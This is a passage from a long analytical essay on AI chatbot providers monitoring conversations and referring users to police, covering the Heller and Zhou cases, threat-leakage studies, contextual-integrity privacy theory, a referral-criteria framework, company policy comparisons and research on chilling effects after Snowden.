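Carli Heller, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, Florida, told the police after her arrest that she used Claude as a diary. According to the arrest report, she wrote at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes the message, in which she said she would do it right now. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day.

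Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and, because of their severity, passed them to human reviewers, who reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained Heller at her home without incident. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September under a Florida law on written threats. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that her bond was $10,000 and that she faces up to 15 years in prison.

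Heller has been charged, but a charge does not establish that she meant what she wrote. The account of how Anthropic handled her conversation also comes from the arrest report, and Tech Times UK reported that the company had not confirmed it.

The messages name a target, a weapon and a time, details that were missing or unclear in many other cases. Almost any referral policy would cover them. In the first, she announced an immediate attack, but it had not happened when she sent the second twenty hours later. A reviewer could take the delay as a sign that the threat was empty, or could equally take the new gun as a sign that she had spent the day preparing. Anthropic had little way to find out which was right, since it could see what she typed but not whether there was a gun in the house.

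The public evidence of danger also differs from that in the Zhou case. Zhou's former girlfriend had many threats on her phone, whereas the evidence against Heller described in the press is what she wrote to Claude. If she was using Claude as a diary, she was not trying to frighten the deputies, who saw her words only because Anthropic sent them. Whether such words amount to a criminal threat is legally disputed. That matters less for prevention, because people who write to themselves about an attack can still carry it out.

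Anthropic has published two conditions for telling the authorities about a user without a legal order. Its policy on government requests makes an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. Constantin quotes its privacy policy, in force since 10 September, as allowing disclosure that the company believes in good faith is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That wording does not require the harm to be imminent. Heller's messages would probably have met both conditions. A user like the one in Tumbler Ridge, who posed a real but slowly developing danger, might meet only the privacy policy's condition.

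A referral also leaves decisions about force, arrest and charges to whoever receives it. In Heller's case, the office she had allegedly threatened received the referral, arrested her and then took over the investigation. McArthur (2022), in *Felony or free speech*, reported that police in Lee County had used the same statute to arrest at least two dozen children since the start of 2020, including a boy who said he had texted a joke to a friend at the end of fifth grade. Another police force might have started by talking to the user at home, or brought a mental health worker. So the harm that a mistaken report does to a harmless user depends partly on where the user lives, and a provider with users all over the world can hardly know every local practice.

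### What attackers reveal, and to whom

Zhou told ChatGPT about a plan he had kept from his target. Researchers of targeted violence have long known that people planning attacks often reveal them to a third party, which they call leakage. The US Secret Service and the Department of Education examined 37 school attacks from 1974 to 2000 for the Safe School Initiative, whose final report appeared in 2002. In 81% of the cases, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning the attack. Almost all of these people were peers, such as friends, schoolmates or siblings. Most attackers had not threatened their targets directly.

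A later Secret Service study, *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), covers 67 plots against American schools that were discovered and stopped between 2006 and 2018. Friends and classmates were again the people most likely to have noticed what the plotters said about their plans, and many of them reported it, though others told no one.

This research supports one part of the case for monitoring, which is that attackers tell others about their plans, and someone who passes on what they say can sometimes stop them. People can now also tell a chatbot, even at hours when their friends are asleep. Unlike a classmate, the chatbot's provider keeps an exact record of what the user said, often over months, and need not worry about losing a friend or being called a snitch.

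A classmate also knows whether the boy who talks about shooting people jokes about everything else too, whether his father keeps guns, and whether he has been acting strangely lately. She can ask him what he meant. The provider has only the transcript and what it can infer from how he uses the service. If she tells the school, it can talk to the boy, his parents and his teachers before anyone considers an arrest, which is how threat-assessment teams are supposed to work. OpenAI has no such relationship with a teenager in British Columbia, so its main choices are to do nothing, show him a helpline, ban him, or call the police.

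The 81% describes how often attackers leaked their plans. The share of people who say such things and go on to attack must be much smaller, for the same reason that most flags are wrong. The study of averted plots cannot show how well reporting works, because it could include only plots that someone discovered, and some of the plotters might have given up on their own.

Reports to the police do not always prevent attacks either. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, FBI, 2018) examined 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Of these, 56% had leaked an intention to commit violence, and in 41% of the cases someone had reported the shooter's worrying behaviour to law enforcement. Police therefore often receive a warning but are unable or unwilling to do enough about it. The study could not include people whom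 a report had stopped, so 41% is not the rate at which reports fail.

Chatbots might also change who hears about a plan. If a boy tells a chatbot what he would once have told a friend, the friend can no longer warn anyone, and the provider's referral only replaces the report she could have made. The referral is a gain if he would otherwise have told no one. Zhou's case looks more like the second kind, at least with regard to his former girlfriend, but nobody has measured how often either happens.

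### How many attacks do referrals prevent?

Any claim that a referral prevented an attack depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Zhou might have killed his former girlfriend, continued harassing her for years, or lost interest by the summer. His arrest would look the same in all three cases, just as Heller's would look the same whether the deputies interrupted a massacre or something less serious.

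The Tumbler Ridge attack happened after OpenAI decided not to report the user, but that does not prove that a report would have stopped it. If OpenAI had made a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack, police would have received some violent writing, perhaps without a named target or a date. They might have visited the home, looked for guns and brought in a doctor, which might have prevented the attack. They might also have found no crime and closed the file. Many people find OpenAI's decision hard to forgive because a report would at least have given police a chance to intervene, though it is unknown how good that chance would have been.

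Knowing the total number of referrals would not be enough to work out how many attacks they prevent. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about 800 a year. Two invented sets of percentages, both consistent with that figure, give very different results. If 5% of those users would otherwise have carried out a serious attack, and police stop half of these, the referrals prevent 20 attacks a year. If only 0.5% would have attacked, and police stop one in ten of these, the referrals prevent one attack every two and a half years.

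The cases reported in newspapers don't show what usually happens after a company refers a user to police. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted Heller's conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August. OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals between July and September, so the public has heard about very few of them. Those few mostly became known because an arrest left a court record. There would be no arrest if an officer visited a novelist and apologised, and probably none if an officer persuaded a desperate man to give his guns to his brother. The public cases therefore leave out both harmless users frightened by a police visit and successful interventions that didn't lead to an arrest, and outsiders can't tell which are more common.

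Researchers could learn more by comparing people whose cases fell just above a provider's threshold for referral with people whose cases fell just below it, and counting how many in each group committed serious violence over the following year. The two groups should be much alike apart from the referral. But the comparison would be slow because serious violence is rare. If 1% of those not referred became violent and referral cut this to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 800 referrals a year, OpenAI would take almost six years to refer that many people, even if every case were borderline.

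More common outcomes would provide evidence sooner. Police could tell providers whether they located the user, found a weapon, discovered threats to a real person or concluded that there was no danger. This would separate cases like Zhou's, where officers found independent evidence, from those based only on what the user wrote, though it would not prove that a report prevented an attack. If officers found independent evidence in half of all referrals, the threshold would look reasonable or even too strict. If they found it in one case in a hundred, police would be visiting hundreds of people a year over things they had written in private, with little apparent benefit.

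### Counting the referrals

For a long time, the public did not know how many users OpenAI had reported to the police. The company declined to tell the Washington Post in August 2026, when Zhou's case became public. That month IT之家, citing USA Today, wrote that OpenAI still seldom reported users on its own initiative. OpenAI has since given a count for the third quarter, which works out to more than two referrals a day, far more than the news coverage had suggested.

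The figure covers a single quarter, after OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Measuring the effect of that change would require a comparable number from before February 2026. If OpenAI used to make 20 referrals a quarter, the shooting led to a tenfold increase, but if it used to make 180, the new criteria changed little and a user who writes like the one in Tumbler Ridge could still go unreported.

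## Does monitoring break the norms under which people talk to a chatbot?

Darren Zhou typed his plan to kill his former girlfriend into ChatGPT, and within a few months OpenAI's reviewers, the FBI, sheriff's deputies, prosecutors and newspaper readers knew about it. Few people would say that OpenAI wronged him. But a harmless user's words can reach the same people, and it is harder to say at what point, if any, the company wrongs her. Many privacy scholars would answer with contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information is passed on according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it.

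### How the theory works

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum tried to explain why surveillance in public places can violate privacy, even though any passer-by could see the same things. She argued that every setting, including the street, has norms about personal information, and that surveillance is wrong when it breaks them. Some norms concern which information fits the setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary. Other norms concern who may be given the information next. A doctor may describe a patient's symptoms to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

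In her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum described each movement of information, which she called a flow, by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality, consent or legal compulsion

Changing any one of these produces a different flow, which may be wrong even if the original was fine. A nurse who tells a surgeon about a patient's drinking is doing her job, but she betrays the patient if she tells his brother.

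Settings also have purposes. Health care exists to cure illness and relieve suffering, and its norms generally help with that, since patients tell their doctors more when they trust them to keep it confidential.

Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, explains how the book judges a new practice. The analyst compares the new flow of information with the settled norms of the setting and presumes that it violates privacy if it departs from them. She then considers whether the practice serves the setting's values well enough to overcome that presumption. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, divide this last step into three levels: who gains and who loses, how the flow affects wider values such as justice and democracy, and how it affects the purposes of the setting itself. A new flow can pass this test even if people dislike it.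 For instance, American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities, which serves public health even though a patient may resent it.

### One message at five stages

The man from the earlier examples types, "He won't be laughing on Monday." Cheon and colleagues divide the route from a chat to a courtroom into five stages. The table applies those stages to his message.

| Stage | Who receives it | What they receive | Why it moves |
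|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The AI model, which the provider runs | The sentence and the rest of the chat | So that the model can answer |
| Detection | The provider's automated systems | The same text, to which they may add a flag | To find misuse or danger |
| Review | Staff or contractors | The flagged chat and its surroundings | To decide whether to act |
| Referral | The police | Some or all of the chat, and perhaps account details | Because the case meets the provider's criteria |
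| Later use | Prosecutors and courts | The chat as possible evidence | To decide on charges and punishment |

At the detection stage, no person has learned anything about the user, and his words have not left the provider's systems. But the provider is now using those words for a second purpose, and its software may have produced new information about him, that he might be dangerous.

Review gives him a human reader. Users of companion apps value a listener that never judges, but judging is a reviewer's job.

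Referral changes how a user's words are shared more than any other stage of monitoring. The company now sends them to police, who can arrest the user. Account details may connect an angry sentence to a name and address, so an officer the user has never met can learn who wrote it.

When the conversations are used later, the aim shifts from preventing harm to punishing the user. The content can also change, as in Zhou's case, where the officer read only Zhou's half of the conversations. A court case can also make the words public, as happened with Carli Heller's messages.

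The sentence the man wrote is also about his manager, who never agreed to any terms of service and has an obvious interest in somebody reading it. A norm based only on the user's wishes would leave out the manager's interests.

Dividing the route this way prevents a good reason for one stage from excusing all the later ones. The police may have good reason to visit the man on Sunday night, but Cheon and colleagues want a judge to consider separately whether a court should convict him for the sentence.

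### What users find acceptable

If norms come from the people who live by them, researchers can learn about those norms by asking those people. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues recruited 300 American ChatGPT users and showed each of them 30 short invented scenarios in which someone had received the participant's own ChatGPT conversations. The study randomly varied seven factors: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, which conversations were involved, whether the user had consented or at least knew, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them on a 100-point scale.

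They disliked most of what they read, with average ratings of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The next table gives some of the estimated effects on appropriateness.

| Change in the vignette | Effect on appropriateness (points) | Statistically detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | Yes |
| User informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 | No |
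| Identifying details left in, instead of removed | −2.03 | Yes |
| Chats not anonymised, instead of anonymised | −1.36 | Yes |
| Recipient a government agency, instead of a hospital | −0.23 | No |
| Purpose fighting terrorism, instead of improving users' experience with AI | −1.41 | No |

Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details mattered. The recipient, the purpose, the type of conversation and the country had no detectable effect. (In one passage Tran and colleagues leave identifying details off the list of factors that affected appropriateness, but their table and abstract include them.)

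Even the factors that mattered had small effects, and the safeguards reduced people's objections only a little. In the statistical model, sharing chats with an American hospital that wanted to improve users' experience with AI scored about 41 with all three safeguards in place, still on the disapproving side of the neutral midpoint of 50. The estimates add up to about 32 for a case closer to a police referral, in which a government agency fighting terrorism receives identifiable chats without the user's knowledge, and to 36 if the user knows.

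The null result for terrorism goes against a common defence of monitoring, that people accept it when the purpose is safety. The study was large enough to give a fairly precise estimate, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way. Fighting terrorism probably made sharing at most a point more acceptable than improving the product did, and may have made it less acceptable.

Still, sharing chats to fight terrorism, as one vignette described, is very different from a referral, because none of the vignettes mentioned a threat or a person in danger. Someone who doesn't want a government agency to have her chats for a general campaign might gladly let the police see one message in which a stranger plans to shoot a named woman. The study found that safety as a general purpose persuaded hardly anyone, but it didn't test whether a specific emergency would.

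The random combinations also make it hard to test the theory. Some participants would have read about a hospital that wanted their chats in order to personalise advertising, or a charity that wanted them to fight terrorism. Under contextual integrity, whether a flow is acceptable depends on how its parameters fit together, so people may accept a hospital using chats to assess mental health but not to sell advertisements. Tran and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor averaged over all the others, so strong reactions to particular pairings could have cancelled out. They acknowledge that their methods could not isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false findings. Participants may also have started to skim after the tenth or twentieth vignette, and phrases such as "not anonymized" are easy to spot.

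Random variation lets researchers separate details that usually occur together. If police referrals always involve named users, for example, only an experiment can show whether people object to the police or to the names. But ratings do not measure behavior. In the same survey, 82% of participants called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that theirs would stay private. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health, and about 27% had used it for mental health support.

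### Eight criteria for a referral

Cheon and colleagues derived eight criteria for a justified referral from how American law and professional norms treat confidential counselling, private messages and online posts. Each criterion is required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. A presumptive criterion allows narrow exceptions if the company has published them in advance. Failing a recommended criterion leaves the user with less protection but does not make the referral unjustified.

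| Criterion | What it asks for | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Harm that is about to occur | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | A person, place or group that is apparent | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | A decision based on facts in the chat, human review, and deciding factors published in advance | Required |
| 5. Appropriate recipient | Police for risks to others only, and crisis support for self-harm | Recommended |
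| 6. Minimal information | Disclosure of the types of information sent, and no more than necessary | Required |
| 7. Later use | Separate control by the state over using the chat to punish its author | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Criteria and procedures published in advance, and word to the user once the risk has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

The strength of each requirement partly reflects how far three sets of American legal rules agree. All three require serious harm, but only California's rules for psychotherapists require an identifiable victim. Although all three also require imminence in some form, Cheon and colleagues made it only presumptive, because a strict test would rule out referring someone who has bought a gun for an attack but not yet chosen a day. Under their exception, a company may refer such a user if the means and preparations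 are concrete and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out.

Heller's messages would probably satisfy the first three criteria. A user who angrily writes that he wants to kill everyone, but shows no sign of a plan, would not qualify, and Cheon and colleagues would at most point him to counselling. The man who wrote about Monday falls between these two cases. His target and day are fairly clear, but he hasn't said what will happen, so a reviewer would have to find the threat elsewhere in his chats.

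Tumbler Ridge is a harder case for the criteria. As far as the public knows, the June 2025 conversations included no date or preparations. If so, the exception would not apply, and OpenAI would have been right not to call the police. Some readers will reject the criteria for that reason, although under a looser rule OpenAI would also report more people who only wrote about guns.

### What the companies' documents disclose

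Cheon and colleagues analysed 27 documents that they collected in October 2026, including privacy policies, terms and safety notices from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three members of the research team judged each company on eight items, for a total of 48 judgments. They left out the seventh criterion because it applies to the state, and judged advance notice and later notice separately.

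All three evaluators agreed on 40 of the 48 judgments in the first round (83%) and on 41 in the final version (85%). A two-to-one majority decided the rest. They agreed on imminence for all six companies, but on minimal information for only three. The evaluators acknowledge that, because they followed the same written guidelines, these rates show that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are right.

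| Company | Risks that may lead to disclosure | Who decides | Limits on sending self-harm cases to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by its safety notice | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff | Was not referring them as of August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Not stated | None stated |
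| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and threats to its property | Not stated | None stated |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated | None stated |
| xAI | Threats to personal safety, rights or property | Not stated | None stated, and no recipient named |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | None stated, and no recipient named |

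None of the six companies requires an identifiable target before it refers a user to the police. Five have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data, but none promises to tell users, once the danger has passed, that the company itself contacted the police.

Anthropic's terms also reserve a right to report users at its "sole discretion". Cheon and colleagues read the emergency exception in Anthropic's policy on government requests as covering only cases where the authorities ask first. If it also covers reports that Anthropic initiates, the company deserves a somewhat better assessment, because it at least names imminent danger as a ground for referral.

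Whether OpenAI's monitoring breaks these norms depends on which of its documents governs. Its April 2026 safety notice describes referrals for imminent and credible risks of harm to others. But in its American privacy policy, updated in September 2026, the company still reserves the right to share users' information with governments for several other reasons, such as protecting its own property or responding to violations of its terms or the law. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT how to hide money he has taken from his employer. Nobody is in physical danger, so the referrals described in the notice don't cover his case, but the privacy policy may still allow OpenAI to report him to the police.

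The evaluators first treated the broad policy as the real limit, so they found that no company had limited its referrals to cases of violence. They then adopted a rule that a provision specifically about referrals takes priority over a general one. After they judged seven affected items again, OpenAI became the only company to pass on severity and imminence.

A cautious user should assume that OpenAI's privacy policy applies, rather than the narrower notice. The policy is newer, and OpenAI kept its broad wording when updating it. The notice also commits the company to reporting imminent threats without promising to report nothing else. Some doubt remains because lawyers often prefer the specific provision to the general one, and OpenAI's investigators presumably work from something closer to the notice. Cheon and colleagues recommend removing that doubt by adding a sentence to the privacy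 policy that limits referrals to the cases in the notice.

A company's terms and notices are weak evidence of what it does. It may refer users very rarely and carefully despite vague terms, or interpret a narrow notice broadly under pressure.

### Choosing the norm

Cheon and colleagues measure every stage against a baseline in which a provider uses a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. They say this baseline is a moral choice, not a norm they observed among users. It puts the burden of proof on the company whenever the evidence is thin. A provider could reply that it has always scanned conversations, so scanning is part of the setting and needs no defence. But Cheon and colleagues accept detection and review if the company discloses their scope and standards, so the disagreement is mainly over referral.

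Prégent sees a more basic difficulty. Nissenbaum's procedure compares a new practice with settled norms, but a new kind of setting may not have any. Analysts then borrow norms from an older setting that looks similar, as Nissenbaum did when she compared searching the web with research in a library, where librarians keep readers' records confidential. Prégent objects that norms get their authority from the setting they grew up in, so they lose it when applied elsewhere. Diamantis adds in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that his local library asked for his driving licence before issuing a card, so if Google is like a library, it could demand the same from anyone who wants to search.

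Talking to a chatbot can be compared to at least three other kinds of communication, and monitoring would break the norms of each at a different point, if at all. If the man had said his sentence to a therapist, it would be no breach for a human to hear it, but the therapist could break confidence only for a serious threat. If he had put it in a private email to a friend, an employee of the email company who read it to look for threats would seem to be intruding even before reporting it to anyone. If he had posted it on a public message board, he could hardly complain that moderators saw it or that one of them called the police.

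Cheon and colleagues draw mainly on counselling and private messages, because people don't write to a chatbot for an audience. That is sensible, but a chatbot conversation is only partly like counselling. A therapist can question a client and ring him the next day, while the provider's reviewer has only a transcript. The comparison alone doesn't show whether providers should report less readily than therapists, because they will make more mistakes, or more readily, because they have fewer other ways to help.

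There may also be no single set of norms for talking to a chatbot. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, point out that one chatbot now corrects grammar, explains contracts and discusses symptoms, each of which calls for different privacy protections. They recommend separate products for separate uses, such as ChatGPT Health. A provider could then apply stricter confidentiality to health conversations than to, say, marketing emails. In a general chatbot, the provider has to examine a conversation to find out which norms apply, which means doing some of the monitoring that those norms might forbid.

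Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, conceded that the relevant settled norms are sometimes impossible to find, but replied that rival theories do no better in such cases. This reply is partly fair, since a theory based on consent also struggles with a user who clicked "accept" on terms she never read. But it doesn't help OpenAI decide whether to report a user.

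### Laws and surveys as substitutes for norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and concluded that none applied it fully. Most described information flows by the theory's five parameters, but all used substitutes for norms, such as statutes or popular preferences, and none took the final step of judging a flow by the values and purposes of its setting. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that laws are a poor substitute because a legal act can still violate privacy, as when someone photographs a stranger on a train. They consider preferences a poor substitute too, because a norm can serve the public even when individuals dislike it, as with disease reporting.

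The nine works included neither study discussed here, but the criticism applies to both. Tran and colleagues measured preferences, and their vignettes never identified who had shared the conversations. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu consider an analysis inconclusive if it omits any of the five parameters. Participants who pictured OpenAI selling their chats may have answered differently from those who pictured a court order.

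Cheon and colleagues took several of their criteria from statutes. In their defence, they treat the statutes as points of comparison and depart from them where they see a moral reason, as with imminence. They also added safeguards that the statutes lack, such as mandatory human review. Tran and colleagues have a more modest defence, since Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves accept surveys as a starting point for finding norms. On that view, the survey shows that a company can't simply assert that its users are comfortable with what it does, but not that whatever users dislike is wrong.

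### When expectations follow the practice

A theory built on settled norms can end up favouring whatever has become customary. Van de Poel (2022) warns of this tendency in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*. Diamantis describes how a company could exploit it by changing its practices so slowly that nobody notices a breach at any single step, with each new practice becoming the norm for judging the next. Nissenbaum admitted in her 2010 book that the theory seems to offer no buffer against such shifts, though she hoped existing social settings would be strong enough to slow them.

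Chatbots could change in this way. OpenAI loosened its criteria for referral after Tumbler Ridge. If it loosens them again after another attack, users in 2030 may assume that a company reports angry people, and an analyst who looked only at their expectations would find nothing wrong. Tran's participants already doubted that their chats would stay private, which shows why expectations are a bad guide, since a person can expect her landlord to read her mail and still be right to object.

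The same conservatism could also work against safety, because an analyst who starts from old norms of confidentiality may presume against a new practice that saves lives. Nissenbaum lets the analyst set aside that presumption if the new practice is better, so how conservative the theory is depends on the analyst's judgment of what the practice achieves. There is little evidence about what referrals achieve.

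### An exception announced in advance

Companies might avoid much of this dispute by stating plainly in the chat window that staff may read threatening conversations and call the police. Confidentiality has long had known exceptions, and users who have read the warning can decide what to say. The survey gives this idea some support, since participants rated sharing about as highly when they had only been informed as when they had been asked for consent. The margin of error allows for a difference of at most about two points.

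*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that clearer policies cannot fix the notice-and-consent model, which assumes that people can understand everything relevant at the moment they agree. A user who opens ChatGPT to fix a recipe cannot foresee what she will want to tell it after a divorce. She also can't judge the chance of a mistaken report, since the companies publish no error rates. Nissenbaum would instead set substantive norms that limit what a company may share, whatever users have agreed to.

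Cheon and colleagues combine the two approaches. They require advance notice, but a company that announced it would report every angry remark would still fail their tests of severity and judgment. This seems right. Advance notice removes the deception, which wrongs a user who believes that nobody will read her words. But it cannot make a bad rule fair to a novelist who has read the warning, needs the tool for her work, and still gets a visit from the police.

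### Judging each stage by its purpose

The last step of Nissenbaum's procedure, which researchers skip most often, requires some view of what conversations with a chatbot are for. People use them for many things, but the man who writes about his manager at night presumably wants to think, calm down or get advice. Detection can help him do that if a flag prompts the chatbot to respond more carefully or suggest a crisis line, but it hinders him if the flag ends the conversation, as it can in Copilot.

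Human review helps the user less, because the reviewer reads the conversation but does not talk to him. It mostly protects other people, though it also protects the user from a referral based on software alone. If the provider has told users about the review and limits who can read what, the user loses only a little privacy.

A referral breaks the norm that he probably had in mind when he typed. It is hard to defend as a service to him, although he is better off if the police stop him than if he kills someone. Protecting the manager's life is a better defence. That is a weighty reason from outside the conversation, but its weight depends on how likely the danger is. It easily outweighs the man's interest in secrecy if he makes a concrete threat against a named person, but it may not if he writes a single ambiguous sentence, because most people who write such sentences would not have hurt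 anyone.

Punishing him for the words alone is the hardest stage to justify. By then the police have met him and can look for weapons and warn his manager, so much of the protection doesn't require a conviction. However, some protection, such as Zhou's ankle monitor and gun ban, comes only through the courts. But Zhou had also harassed a real woman. When the only evidence is what someone typed to a chatbot, a conviction punishes them for words they may never have meant anyone to read.

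## Do people say less when they believe they are being watched?

If a court convicts someone for words she typed only to a chatbot, other users may read about it and stop writing things that are lawful. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech, reading or help-seeking because they fear surveillance or punishment. Much of the evidence for it comes from a single event, the publication in June 2013 of documents leaked by Edward Snowden. They showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting phone records and internet communications on a vast scale, and suggested that large technology companies were involved. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) cites a Pew survey in which 87% of American adults had heard at least a little about such monitoring by 2014.

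### Fear of punishment, or pressure to conform

The law professor Frederick Schauer gave the classic account in 1978. He described a chilling effect as deterrence that reaches people who have done nothing wrong. Laws are vague, courts make mistakes and a defence costs money, so even someone who stays within the law takes a risk when she speaks. In notation that is not Schauer's, she speaks only if

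*v* > *πL*

where *v* is what speaking is worth to her, *π* is the chance of legal trouble as she sees it, and *L* is what that trouble would cost her. Her estimate of *π* can be far too high and still silence her.

The privacy scholar Daniel Solove later added harms other than prosecution. A reader may worry that a record of her reading will leak, that officials will label her a deviant, or that a criminal will use the data against her. Solove compares these risks to pollution, because many small ones can together change the atmosphere of a society.

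In his later work, including a recent book, Jonathon Penney explains the effects of surveillance mainly through conformity. He argues that people who feel watched and aren't sure of the rules look for what others seem to consider normal and adjust to it. On this view, surveillance also makes what people still say blander and more conventional.

| Account | What people try to avoid | Who should hold back most | On which subjects |
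|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (Schauer) | Mistaken punishment | People with much to lose, or with little trust in the courts | Anything close to a crime, such as explosives or threats |
| Exposure (Solove) | Leaks, labels and misuse of records | People with something to hide, lawful or not | Embarrassing or stigmatised subjects |
| Conformity (Penney) | Standing out from a perceived norm | People who think they are in a minority, or are unsure of the norm | Unpopular opinions and anything that seems odd |

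The accounts make different predictions about whether someone would ask an AI about an extramarital affair. Where adultery is legal, someone who fears only the law would still ask, while someone who fears exposure or disapproval might not. The accounts also imply different remedies. If OpenAI promised that fiction would never lead to a referral, that would reassure a novelist who feared the police, but not one who hated the thought of a stranger reading her murder scenes.

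### How to measure silence

Schauer himself conceded that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Solove explained that this is because nobody can observe what people would have said without the surveillance, and anyone can claim to have held back.

In a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 28% of American writers said they had cut back on or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. In a Pew survey, 25% of people who knew about the NSA's surveillance programmes said they had changed how they used technology. But people tend to report more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows, so these figures are probably too high.

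Records of behaviour avoid that problem. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, write that empirical methods have made digital surveillance much easier to understand since the arrival of the internet. Websites count their visitors whether or not anyone plans a study, so a researcher can later compare the months before an unexpected event with the months after it.

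The usual method is an interrupted time series. The researcher fits a line to the counts before the event and another to the counts after it:

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁(time) + *β*₂(after) + *β*₃(time since the event) + error

Here *Y* is the number of views in a month, *β*₁ is the trend before the event, *β*₂ is the sudden jump or fall at the event, and *β*₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. Extending the old trend past the event estimates what would have happened without it. A sudden break at a date the researcher did not choose is better evidence than a lower average, because slow changes such as a site's declining popularity should not cause a break. The argument fails if something else changed at about the same time, or if the old trend was about to end anyway.

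### Reading about terrorism after Snowden

Penney applied this method to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a list the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled 81 million.

Average monthly views fell by 19% after the disclosures, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney's regression showed an immediate fall of more than 30% but no detectable change in the long-term trend. Penney then found that two months had distorted the results, November 2012 and July 2014, when conflicts in Gaza drew many readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the immediate fall was 24%, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. The evidence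 for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving out the Hamas article. Leaving it out is reasonable because the wars caused those spikes, but Penney did so after seeing the first results.

People who badly wanted to know about a war also looked it up despite any fear they had. The Hamas article had about 929,000 views in November 2012, during an eight-day conflict, and 1.22 million in July 2014, a year after Snowden's disclosures and during a fifty-day conflict. The comparison is rough because the conflicts differed so much in length.

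Penney next narrowed the group to the 30 articles that should worry readers most, and compared them with articles on other subjects.

| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Statistically detectable? | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | −26% | Yes | Turned from rising to falling |
| 23 articles on domestic security | −19% | No | No detectable change |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | −2% | No | Kept falling as before |
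| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes | Kept rising |

A set of the site's most popular articles showed no detectable fall either. Penney subtracts the 15% fall across Wikipedia from the 26% and attributes much of the remaining 11 percentage points to surveillance.

The table supports him less strongly than he suggests. The security articles fell by 19% and the terrorism articles by 26%, and two falls can be similar in size even when only one is statistically detectable. Correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months widened the gap to 25% against 7%, which helps his case but also shows how much the comparison depends on the statistical model. He fitted a separate regression to each group, but a single model of the difference between them would have been a better test.

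If surveillance drove readers away, the terrorism articles on the most privacy-sensitive topics should also have lost the most readers. Penney had 415 online participants rate each topic's sensitivity. Of the 47 articles that remained without Hamas, he grouped 30 as sensitive, and the raters found nearly all of the other 17 less so. Views of those 17 fell by roughly 23% in June, almost as much as views of the sensitive ones. The later trend fits the theory better. Relative to views in May 2013, it worsened by about 4.5% a month for the sensitive articles and 1.4% for the rest. So the slow decline looks more like a response to surveillance than the sudden drop does, though an interrupted time series is best at attributing the sudden drop to an event.

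Participants rated how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average rating was 2.62. Penney treats this as a sign of potential chilling, and it was higher than the other ratings, but it is below the midpoint of 3, meaning that participants on average thought avoidance somewhat unlikely.

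### What could mimic a chilling effect

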